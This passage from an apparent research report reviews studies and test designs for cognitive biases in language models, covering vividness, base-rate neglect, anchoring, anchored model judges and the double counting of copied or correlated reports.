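Without a base rate, the tester can't calculate the right answer, because that depends on what the model already believes about such tablets. But the plain and vivid versions should still get the same answer. Suppose the model starts with an estimate of 5% that carries the weight of 20 observations, or Beta(1, 19). The table shows the resulting estimate if the model counts the case once, as it should, or ten times.

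| | No base rate | Base rate stated |
|---|---|---|
| Before the case | 5.0% | 14.1% |
| Case counted once | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| Case counted as ten | 36.7% | 17.8% |

The same mistake inflates the estimate by 27 points in one column and by 3 points in the other. A smaller effect of vividness when the prompt states a base rate therefore doesn't show that the model is weighing the case any better. A fairer measure is the number of plain cases that would move the estimate as far as the vivid case does, which the tester can find by adding prompts with two or three plain cases.

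The tester can also ask people to rate both versions in advance for how vivid they are and how much they reveal about the frequency of rashes. The tester should keep only items whose two versions differ in vividness but reveal equally much about the frequency. The test also needs more than one item, since a model might react oddly to a particular detail, such as a wedding.

### How firm the effect is in people

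The evidence for a vividness effect in people is weaker than is often assumed. In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments and found little support for the effect, which they called elusive. Later work often compares stories with statistics, but this doesn't isolate vividness, because a story about one patient and a figure for 200 patients also differ in how much evidence they provide. The welfare story that Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett used changed readers' attitudes, but that alone doesn't show that its vividness was the reason.

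Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, gave people the same statistical problem in two forms. In one, urn A contains 80% green balls and urn B contains 20%. A computer picks urn A with 25% probability, draws a ball from the chosen urn, and the ball is green. In the other, 25% of taxis are green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time reports that the taxi in an accident was green. Given this evidence, the probability that the computer picked urn A, or that the taxi was green, is 57%.

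Few people gave an answer near 57%. In the urn version, many answered 25%, the base rate, while others answered 80% or 50%. In the taxi version, many more answered 80%, relying on the witness and ignoring how rare green taxis are. When the same people solved both problems, much of the difference came from individuals who switched between 25% and 80%. The average answer in the urn version was 52%, close to 57% even though hardly anyone had combined the two pieces of information. A tester should therefore look at a model's individual answers here too.

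The taxi story is more lifelike than the urn problem, but it also changes the source of the evidence and the whole setting, so the study doesn't isolate vividness. Bordalo and colleagues argue that their results depend on which features of a problem stand out. More people ignored the base rate when the researchers made the evidence more accurate, which supports this explanation.

*Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to adding detail while holding the evidence fixed. One group read a story and estimated which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Some clues pointed to one suspect, and others were details of the investigation that were equally likely whoever was guilty. A second group read the same story, but with the useless details replaced by a message saying that there was no new information. A third group solved an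 equivalent problem with urns.

The useless details changed people's estimates by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 10 in the urn version and 5 after the "no information" message. But people often moved to exactly 50%, even when they had been fairly sure who did it. Albertazzi and colleagues classified 37% of participants in the story group as resetting their beliefs this way, compared with 9% in the group that got the message. This resembles the dilution effect, where irrelevant details weaken the influence of useful evidence. The evidence for that effect isn't entirely firm, since people who updated step by step in an earlier urn experiment mostly ignored neutral evidence.

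A pull towards 50% could easily be mistaken for a vividness effect. If a model's estimate of the rash rate rises from 15% to 30% after the wedding story, the model may have given that case too much weight, or the extra detail may have pulled the estimate towards 50%. A tester can tell these apart by adding a vivid case that points the other way, such as a patient who got no rash and danced bare-armed at the wedding. Overweighting would lower the estimate, while a pull towards 50% would raise it again.

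### What researchers have tested in models

No published experiment seems to have tested how far a 2026 model's estimate of a global fact moves when a case is made more vivid but its evidence stays the same. Existing studies vary other things, such as whether a case is present at all, so they give only indirect evidence about the effect of vividness.

Generics are claims about a whole category that don't give a number, such as "ticks carry Lyme disease". People often accept them even when most members of the category don't fit, and a common explanation is that the property is striking or dangerous. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) found that strikingness had almost no effect on which generics language models accepted, while factuality mattered most. Strikingness had a clear effect only when the researchers changed the models' internal activations by far more than those activations differ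 between real statements. This is mild evidence against a general bias toward striking claims. But the test concerns what models learned in training, and a model that shows no such bias there could still give too much weight to a harrowing case in its context.

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models with multiple-choice questions about availability, the tendency to judge by how easily examples come to mind. In one question, the user has just heard about a plane crash and asks whether to fly. OpenAI's o4-mini gave what the researchers counted as the biased answer about 2% of the time, GPT-4.1 4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the smallest models, gave it 51% of the time. Across all models, more detailed instructions reduced the share of biased answers from 28% to about 13%.

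That result looks reassuring for large models, but the question is easy because models have probably read many times that flying is safer than driving. The study also varied the detail of the instructions, not the vividness of the story. A question about an invented tablet or a company's own database would be a much harder test.

### What CogBias measures

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all now old models. It compared their answers to each question with and without something that might bias them. In one example, a marketing manager estimates the chance that a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed. The second version adds that a competitor recently launched a similar line and gained 25% in market share.

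This test varies whether a relevant, recent case is present, but not how vivid the case is. A competitor's success is some evidence that the product will sell, so a manager should raise the estimate a little. But for these questions, Huang and colleagues treat the answer without the case as correct and count a change of more than 10 points as bias. The prompt gives no success rate for similar launches, so nobody can calculate how large the change should be.

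Across all the judgement questions, the added text lowered the average answer by 4.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen. These averages cover 30 different biases, so they are very little help in judging the effects of availability or base rates. The questions come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, GPT-4o scored 0.13 for availability and 0.60 for anchoring, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no bias.

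The coverage of the two biases is also confusing. Huang and colleagues include availability in their classification but list it among the biases their benchmark doesn't cover. They say the judgement questions include base-rate neglect, but it isn't one of the 30 biases that Malberg and colleagues report. *CogBias* therefore isn't good evidence on either bias.

Huang and colleagues then tried to reduce bias in Llama and Qwen with steering vectors. They found each vector by comparing the model's internal activations after an instruction to trust a mental shortcut with its activations after an instruction to distrust it. One pair of instructions mentioned events that are "vivid, recent, or emotionally striking", but the task that followed, choosing between two chatbots' answers, included no vivid event.

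Steering reduced the share of biased answers to the judgement questions by 28% on average. However, random directions worked almost as well, and the vectors for one type of bias worked about as well on the others, so much of the reduction may come from disturbing the model's usual answers in general. The judgement vector also lowered scores on other benchmarks, by 19 points for Qwen but by less than 1 point on average for Llama. A written reminder to think carefully and use only objective facts did not help on the judgement questions, and agreement with the supposedly correct answer fell by 4.4 points.

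### Base rates without a vivid case

If a model can't use a stated base rate even when the prompt contains nothing distracting, a vivid case isn't needed to explain its errors. In the study of multiple estimates, Jhang also tested whether models can use a stated base rate, using 20 scenarios in which a test gives a positive result. The prompts stated the base rate (1%, 10% or 30%) and how often the test is right and wrong. For a test that detects 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the probability that a positive result is right is 8%, 50% or 79%, respectively.

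All the models, including gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and even the small Qwen3-8B, were almost perfect when they gave a single number. Current models therefore don't show the classic form of base-rate neglect, at least when the prompt includes every number they need. This is good evidence that they can do the calculation, but it doesn't show that they will do it when a story contains no cue to calculate.

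A small follow-up gives some reason to doubt that they always will. Jhang put similar problems into prose and tested two weaker models on them without reasoning mode, using only four problems per condition. The average error was 11 points for GPT-4o-mini and 30 for Qwen3-8B. The two Qwen results aren't directly comparable because the answer format and the way the model was run also changed. The stories also weren't designed to be moving, so the results show at most that prose makes the numbers harder to use.

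The Harvard study, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tests judgements about particular people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were given a description of a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They estimated who was the doctor, then estimated again after the prompt added that the man, or in other runs the woman, had recently performed surgery. Both models' second estimates were close to the answer implied by their own numbers.

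But this is a weak test of base-rate neglect because the evidence is almost conclusive. In at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery. On that estimate, the person who operated must be the doctor, whatever share of doctors are men. A model that ignored the base rate would therefore give nearly the same answer as one that used it correctly. The base rate would matter only if the clue were weaker, such as that the person had worked a night shift.

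The study varied the person's gender and the order of the questions but did not vary vividness. Claude answered 100% in all 210 sessions where it first estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, but its median answer was 95% when that question came last. In other experiments, both models condemned a person who had made the same kind of statistical judgement. Answers to questions about social groups may therefore reflect a model's views on fairness as well as its use of statistics, which is one reason to test vividness with tablets or tools first.

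### Prompts that mention a recent patient

Medical benchmarks come closest to testing a single case against the rest of a model's information. In 2024 Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues introduced BiasMedQA, which adds misleading sentences to medical exam questions. In the recency version, the added text mentions a recent patient with a different diagnosis. Several later studies use the same idea, and *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) uses the template "Recently, there was a patient with similar symptoms diagnosed with", followed by one of the wrong answers.

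A sentence like this describes a case, makes it recent, and names a wrong answer just before the model has to choose. If the model then picks that answer, it may have inferred too much from one patient, or it may have treated the sentence as a hint from whoever wrote the question. These prompts also don't vary vividness, because the patient has no name, history or visible suffering.

*HALF* (2025) repeated BiasMedQA with newer models. o4-mini answered 92% of the questions correctly without misleading sentences, and adding them lowered its accuracy by an average of only 1.9 points. DeepSeek V3 was the most affected, with accuracy falling by 25 points when the added sentence suggested that a wrong diagnosis was common among similar patients (the frequency cue) and by 20 points when it suggested that other people agreed on a wrong answer.

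The frequency cue also caused the largest drops across models, but it is much closer to a statistic than to a vivid case. If most similar patients have had a certain disease, that is a good reason to consider it. The model's answer is wrong on the exam because the other details in the question support a different diagnosis. A model that follows the cue may be overweighting a base rate, the opposite of base-rate neglect.

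*HIVMedQA* (2025) added a sentence to one question stating that the model had recently diagnosed lung cancer in a patient with similar symptoms. The average score of NVLM-70B, an open model, fell from 5 to 2.6 because it no longer found the right diagnosis, but it didn't answer lung cancer either. The extra sentence seems to have confused the model, so this isn't a clear example of overweighting the earlier patient. The result also comes from only one question.

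Better controls would make these prompts much more informative. The tester could compare four additions to the same question:

- a recent patient with similar symptoms who had the wrong diagnosis
- a recent patient whose diagnosis isn't among the answers
- the wrong diagnosis in a sentence that mentions no patient
- the first patient again, with vivid details that have no medical meaning

The difference between the first and last additions would measure the effect of vividness, while the third would show how much of the effect comes from naming the answer alone. Asking for the probability of each diagnosis would also help, since a vivid case could make a wrong answer more probable without making it the model's first choice. How much the probability should change depends on the disease. A recent patient with flu makes flu more likely in the next patient from the same town, because it spreads,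 but a recent patient with lung cancer should make almost no difference. Similarly, a past failure that an agent retrieves from its memory matters much more if the fault may still be present.

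## Testing numbers that carry no evidence

Anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards a number that carries no information about the answer. It is the limiting case of overweighting, because the correct weight is zero. A random-number generator is equally likely to print 20 whether a tool succeeds in 60% or 90% of its runs, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the model's estimate of the success rate shouldn't move. Any consistent movement is an error, so the tester doesn't need to know the model's prior or how many observations that prior is worth.

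### The anchoring index

The usual design asks the same question after a low number and after a high one. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known version, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of African countries in the UN was higher or lower than that, and then estimated it. The median estimate was 25% after 10 and 45% after 65. The anchoring index divides the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors:

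(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimate moved as far as the anchor did. Some researchers use medians, as here, and others use means.

For quantities with no upper limit, such as lengths or prices, Jhang calculates the index with logarithms and sets the anchors at 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. For a bridge 600 metres long, the anchors are 900 and 400 metres. If a model answers 660 after the high anchor and 550 after the low one, the index is ln(660/550) / ln(900/400), or 0.22.

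Any shift that high and low numbers cause equally cancels out of the index, so the tester also needs a control prompt with no number. Other design choices can also lead researchers to different conclusions. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with 2,430 versions of one anchoring test, which combine nine models with different system prompts, anchor distances, ways of presenting the anchor, questions and rules for outliers.

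### When a number could be a hint

Although the wheel picks the number at random, a model may treat the number in "is it higher or lower than 65?" as evidence. People who ask such questions usually pick a plausible number, so a reader who knows nothing about the subject could reasonably move their estimate towards it.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested both kinds of number. For 60 questions, they first asked the model whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given value, and then asked it for an estimate. For another 40, they put an irrelevant sentence before the question. For example, "The slot machine stopped on 114" came before a question about the weight of a pelican. The table gives the share of questions on which they found a clear effect.

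| Model | After a comparison question | After an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 33% | 5% |

In the larger models, effects were much more common with the comparison question, where some movement in the answers may be reasonable. But the two columns use different criteria, and neither distinguishes movement towards the number from movement away from it, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

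Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found an even sharper contrast in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The index was exactly 0 for known facts and close to 1 for quantities of invented commodities. Bose points out that relying on the anchor may be rational for invented commodities, because the model had no other information. Telling the model that it was taking part in an anchoring study made no difference.

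Jhang's design includes a control for this. It presents the same numbers once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as coming from a reliable reference source. Suppose a tester asks what percentage of an unfamiliar tool's runs succeed, after mentioning either 20 or 90. **The answers in this table are invented.**

| Source of the number | Average answer after 20 | Average answer after 90 | Index |
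|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number generator | 66% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Test report on a similar tool | 45% | 80% | 0.50 |

Only the 0.10 is clearly an error. The gap of 0.40 shows that the model takes the source into account. An index of 0.50 in both rows would mean that it treats a random number like a test result. If the index is 0 in both rows, the model may already know the answer, so the questions should be ones it can't answer from memory.

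### Six small open models

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured anchoring from answer probabilities instead of sampled answers. The six models, all small and now old, were Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B, Phi-2, Falcon-RW-1B, GPT-Neo-125M and GPT-2. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo averaged the possible answers, from 0% to 100%, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. This average can reveal a shift even when the most probable answer stays the same.

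Five questions asked what share of UN members belonged to a group, such as Asian or French-speaking countries. Before each question, a spinner or similar device had stopped at 10 or 65. The questions were then repeated with other pairs of anchors, also 55 points apart. The original question about African countries served only as a check, because its published results may have been in the training data.

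Higher anchors mostly raised the estimates, but the models differed a great deal. The shifts were relatively large in Gemma-2B and Falcon-RW-1B and generally smaller in GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and Phi-2. Llama-2-7B's shifts varied most between questions and were sometimes away from the anchor. With the anchors 10 and 65, the median shift across the six models was 7.2 percentage points, an index of 0.13. The prompts also included a comparison question, so anchoring may not explain all of this shift.

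The study also tried to attribute the effect to parts of the prompt. It divided each prompt into the opening sentence, the comparison question, the final question and the anchor. Valencia-Clavijo ran all 16 combinations of these four parts and calculated how much adding the anchor changed the log-probability of each answer, averaged over the combinations of the other three parts.

These attributions often disagreed with the shifts in the estimates. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor usually raised the estimate, but its attributed contribution was smaller than the low anchor's. One likely reason is that the summary figure averages over all 101 answers, so it measures whether the anchor makes percentages in general more probable rather than whether it makes high percentages more probable than low ones. The shifts are therefore the better guide to anchoring. The paper's overall ranking combines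 both measures and puts Falcon-RW-1B fifth of six despite its large shifts.

### Confidence and accuracy

Hillary Owusu and Naomi Feldman (2026) found that a model's susceptibility to anchors depends on how confident it is. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) summarises the result as showing that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate.

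This is what we would expect if a model treated the anchor as weak evidence. Real evidence should move an uncertain estimate further than a confident one. A random number should move neither, so the effect is an error even when the model is uncertain, but testers are more likely to find it there. A test on well-known facts may find no anchoring in a model that is easily swayed on questions about a company's in-house database. Testers can gauge the model's uncertainty beforehand by asking each question many times without an anchor and seeing how widely the answers vary.

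*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found a similar effect in a test without numbers. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on items such as code or meals, either in a new conversation or after a series of earlier verdicts. The average shift in verdicts was about twice as large, relative to its spread, for items on which the model's verdicts had varied most in new conversations.

Success on reasoning questions doesn't rule out anchoring either. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, an AI decision model, on nine questions whose intuitive answers are wrong, and Jev was right in all 500 responses to each. But when the prompt for a shoplifting case began with the sum of two dice, changing only that sum changed the average sentence implied by Jev's answers. A sentence has no single correct length, which probably leaves more room for an irrelevant number to affect the answer.

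### Tracing the effect inside a model

Researchers have studied the mechanism with activation patching. They run a model on two prompts that differ in the anchor, then copy some of the activations (the numbers that the model's components compute) from the first run into the second. If copying a component's activations moves the second run's answer towards the first's, that component carries part of the effect.

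Huang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions that had shown anchoring. The activations at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and even there no more than those at the words naming the question's subject. The researchers concluded that anchoring is a shallow effect that arises while the model is still combining neighbouring words into larger units of meaning.

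Owusu and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 estimation questions, each with nine answer options. One question had a correct answer of 27 days, a low anchor of 15 and a high anchor of 49. The anchor came in a sentence about a slot machine, and the control prompt replaced it with a string of X's with the same number of tokens. The researchers measured how much the anchor reduced the model's preference for the correct option over the option equal to the anchor.

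They used a faster approximation of patching to rank all components, and all connections between them, by contribution. To test a ranking, they kept the top-ranked parts as they were in the control run and replaced everything else with activations from the anchored run. A score of 1 would mean that even a tiny set of parts fully restored the control result. With the best method for each, connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, and whole components between 0.60 and 0.71. Connections are a finer unit, so somewhat higher scores are expected, but the result gives little support to the idea that someone could simply remove a few "biased" components.

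Low and high anchors seem to act through much the same pathways. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections for low anchors were also in the top 5% for high anchors. Connections chosen with low anchors also worked almost as well for high anchors, and vice versa.

However, important connections started mostly in the earlier layers in Llama and in the middle to late layers in Qwen, so the early location that Huang and colleagues found may be specific to Llama. Instruction tuning also changed which connections mattered most. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections from the instruction-tuned Qwen restored only 29% of the effect in the base model, compared with 92% for the base model's own top 5%.

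This mechanism may be partly specific to multiple-choice questions. The anchor was always one of the nine options, so a model that copied a number from earlier text, much as an induction head does, would also favour it. Comparing the anchor with X's can't rule out this copying. A further control could use a number close to one of the options but not equal to any of them.

### Earlier scores and model judges

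Companies often use models to judge other models' output, and a judge's prompt may include a score from an earlier round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below 4.

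Average ratings fell in all eight models, and the fall was statistically clear in seven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its ratings by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1 by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B barely changed its ratings. The share of ratings at or above 4, the threshold for accepting a text, fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

The size of the earlier score sometimes made no difference. Without the added information, GPT-4.1 gave one creative text a 5 with 93% probability. With it, the probability of a 4 rose to almost 100%, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The anchoring index between those two scores would be about 0, even though adding the information lowered the rating. On a summarisation task, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's rating by 0.27 points, which is closer to ordinary anchoring.

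The judges also could not have known that the earlier scores were random. A genuine low score is evidence that a text has problems, so a judge could reasonably take it into account. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matching condition with an irrelevant number, so their study can't show how much of the fall is due to anchoring. Either way, counting the second rating as an independent opinion is a problem.

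They also tested GPT-4.1 on messages that people had sorted into three categories. For 219 messages, showing it a wrong label as an earlier verdict lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%. For another 222, which an older classifier had labelled wrongly, showing that classifier's label cut the share GPT-4.1 labelled correctly from 22% to 11%. Every label shown was wrong, so these tests don't show whether earlier labels would help or harm in ordinary use, where some would be right.

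### What anchoring reveals about learning from episodes

If a model's estimate shifts after it sees a random number, the model can change its estimate without evidence. That shift doesn't show how the model weighs a real failure, which is evidence. A model with an anchoring index of 0 could still treat one failed run as if it were twenty, and an easily anchored model might weigh the failure correctly by counting the runs.

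Anchoring can also affect the other tests in this report, because episodes often contain numbers. In the test with 206 successes in 240 runs, the failure report might mention "job 12" in half of the prompts and "job 88" in the other half. If the estimated success rate is higher after job 88, some of the episode's apparent effect comes from its numbers. A stated base rate could also act as an anchor, so a model may stay close to it because of anchoring and still look properly cautious. To check this, the tester can vary the number of observations behind the rate while keeping the rate the same. A model that weighs the evidence correctly should stay closer to the rate when it rests on more observations, whereas anchoring alone would pull the estimate equally in each case.

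Episodes can also push a judgement in the opposite direction. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a written policy, a borderline request such as a refund claim, and three very similar past cases. Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, but the researchers detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

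When the past cases came without decisions, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial. The gap ranged from 13 to 41 points. In one example, the past cases involved guests who had no hot water at all, and the new guest complained that it ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek called this a minor inconvenience. A tester who looks only for movement towards the episode would miss this effect, or mistake it for a sign that the model gives past cases too little weight.

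## Checking for copies, selection and unreliable sources

An agent that searches its logs or the news will often find several accounts of the same event. If a model counts five reports of one outage as five outages, it will overestimate how common outages are. In addition, journalists mostly write about unusual events, so a reader can learn very little about the share of flights that crash from a week of crash reports.

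Copies are common. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched a random sample of 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since the sample left out most of the collection, including many of the matching articles. They classified 150 of the matched pairs. The two outlets had used the same news-agency story in 52 pairs, had the same owner in 40, and had licensed the same content in 22. Another 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages.

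A tester can check whether a model accounts for copied reports by keeping the content of the reports the same and changing the number of records that contain it, whether the prompt says the records have a common origin, or the source named on the label.

### The same content in one record or several

Metales and colleagues wrote claims about invented people, so the models had little evidence except the reports. The researchers then asked the models whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates.

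| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, with a note that they are reprints | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 0% | 100% |

A second editor's decision to publish the story might justify giving a reprint a little extra weight, but it can't justify a rise from 6% to 71%. Llama accepted nothing when all three copies came from one outlet, so it seems to have responded to the number of outlets, while phi4 responded to repetition as well. The rise in acceptance from one report to three copies was not statistically significant for either Gemini model, though Flash had almost no room to rise.

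These percentages may exaggerate how much the models' beliefs changed, because a small change in probability can turn a "false" into a "true". More copies didn't always have more effect. With ten copies, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4, so a tester should try several numbers of copies. Copies also had less effect when the claim contradicted a well-known fact. Three copies of such a claim raised phi4's acceptance only from 7% to 24%.

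Repeated text and additional sources usually come together, but Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated them. They showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or product. One table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user, and the models tended to prefer the government's version. Then the researchers strengthened the user's side in three ways:

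- Repeating the table under a second user's name shifted the answer probabilities by an average of 34 percentage points.
- Repeating it under the same user's name shifted them by 30 points.
- Naming both users above a single table shifted them by only 6 points.

Unlike a repeat from the same user, the same statement from a second user is at least some extra evidence. These models therefore responded mainly to the repeated text, as we might expect if they partly rely on copying earlier text. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer options directly, without letting the models reason first.

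Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, kept even the words and their order the same in each comparison. They presented four 40-word passages from one document, all supporting the same side of a disputed question, as either one record or four. Splitting the passages into four records raised the probability of that side's answer by 10.3 to 32.7 percentage points across four small open models and two datasets. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9.1 to 31.8 points.

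Some of this effect came from formatting, since four records need more headers and labels than one. In a stricter test, both versions had six slots, the same headers and the same number of tokens. The text filled one slot in one version and four in the other. All 16 differences were still in the expected direction, but they ranged from only 0.6 to 13.3 points.

The effect was also less regular with new material. Liu and colleagues wrote four texts in different genres from a single advertising brief for a fictional product. Splitting these texts raised the probability by 9.7 to 27.4 points in three models and lowered it by 4.4 points in Mistral-7B. With texts from four independent sources, merging them lowered Qwen3-8B's probability by 41 points in one order and raised it by 50 in the reverse order. Averaging the two orders makes the effect look small, so a tester should report each order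 separately.

Treating split records as separate evidence isn't always the model's mistake. If nothing shows that four records come from one document, a reader could sensibly take them for four sources, and the error lies with whoever split the document. Liu and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the origins from the text alone if different origins could have produced the same text. A tester who wants to call double counting an error should therefore state the records' origin in the prompt.

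### Stating a common origin

In the tests by Metales and colleagues, a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to Llama or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 76% to 0%, which is too far, because three copies are worth one report and this model accepted 64% of the claims after one report. With the note, it also accepted none of the true claims about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story, so testers should always compare the result with that for a single report.

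A model can also recognise that sources share an origin and then fail to take this into account. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with clinical trials, which often lead to several papers. In one example, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model first read the main paper on the STRIVE trial, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or a paper on a separate trial, ARISE.

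When asked which of the two additions came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all 10 calls. When asked in separate calls to combine the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration in all 5. The same happened with two other treatments. In two further examples, the error occurred in 4 of 5 calls. The error disappeared when the prompt labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to group the evidence by trial.

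That is a clear failure, but it rests on five examples, since repeated calls with the same text are not new cases. The main measure was also a yes-or-no label. A later analysis can add useful detail about a trial, so the label doesn't show how overconfident the model became.

### Reports that are partly independent

Many reports are only partly independent. Two reporters who interview the same witness will both repeat the witness's mistakes, but each may also mishear something. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built a test of such cases that has exact answers.

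In each problem, a hidden fact is either 0 or 1, and two sources make three reports each. A source has the right value with probability *a*, and each of its reports flips that value with probability *e*. The researchers chose *a* and *e* so that a single report was always right 65% of the time, while the correlation between reports from the same source varied. The prompt stated all these numbers. If all three reports from a source agree, their likelihood ratio is

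[a(1−e)³ + (1−a)e³] / [(1−a)(1−e)³ + ae³]

The first term in the numerator covers the case where the source is right and every report is faithful, and the second covers the case where the source is wrong and every report flips the source's value. With a correlation of 0.3, *a* is 0.749 and *e* is 0.199, so the ratio is 2.87. The ratio for a single report is 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Since the log likelihood ratios of independent reports add, the three reports carry as much evidence as ln 2.87 / ln 1.86 = 1.7 independent reports.

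| Correlation between reports | Correct worth of three agreeing reports | Correct probability, starting from 50% | Worth in Claude Haiku 5.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.0 | 86% | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 1 (always identical) | 1.0 | 65% | 2.9 |

All but 3 of the 5,952 answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.1 percentage points of the exact probability. Haiku gave the reports too much weight at every level. When the reports were always identical, it counted three almost as if they were independent, which would move an estimate from 50% to about 86% instead of the correct 65%. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the prior. At the two middle levels, it counted three agreeing reports as less than one.

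Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning mode off. As with the coin tosses, the difference may therefore come more from reasoning than from the models. Haiku could still write some text before its answer. When the researchers told it not to, in a follow-up with 998 of the problems, it gave 75 answers within 0.1 points of the exact probability, down from 375.

This is good evidence that current models can avoid double counting when the prompt contains every number they need. Real reports, however, rarely state their correlation. In another follow-up, the prompt described the dependence only in words and left out *a* and *e*. Opus treated three agreeing reports as worth 1.86 at the level where the exact figure is 1.70, which is still quite close given that it could no longer calculate the exact answer.

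Shao and colleagues also tested an instruction to use only the first report from each source. This works when later reports are copies, but when they are independent, it gives an estimate of 65% where the evidence justifies 86%. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, and their average squared error on independent reports rose from almost zero to 0.044. Haiku's error on independent reports also rose, from 0.014 to 0.043, but its error fell from 0.031 to 0.001 when the reports were always identical.

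### Changing the source label

A source label can be evidence, since some sources are right more often than others. Schuster and colleagues found that models generally trusted government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals. That order is a reasonable rule of thumb, but nobody can calculate how far the label "government agency" should move an estimate. In Jhang's tests, introducing a sentence with "someone said" usually reduced its effect, and it is equally unclear how large that reduction should be.

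A stated track record is easier to use. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave models two sources that disagreed and stated how often each had been right before. It then swapped the two records and measured how much each model's choices changed. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol all identified the more reliable source at least 98% of the time. But swapping the records changed GPT-5.4's choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 33 for Opus 4.7 and 100 for GPT-6 Sol.

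The models' order reversed when the researchers varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points, Opus 4.7's by 55 and GPT-6 Sol's by 1. GPT-6 Sol may still take independence into account. If it always follows the source with the better track record, independence could affect its confidence without changing its choice. Asking for a probability would show whether it does.

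When Metales and colleagues attributed three identical reports to well-known outlets (Reuters, AP and BBC News), acceptance fell from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop could be sensible, since three rival organisations wouldn't normally publish the same text word for word.

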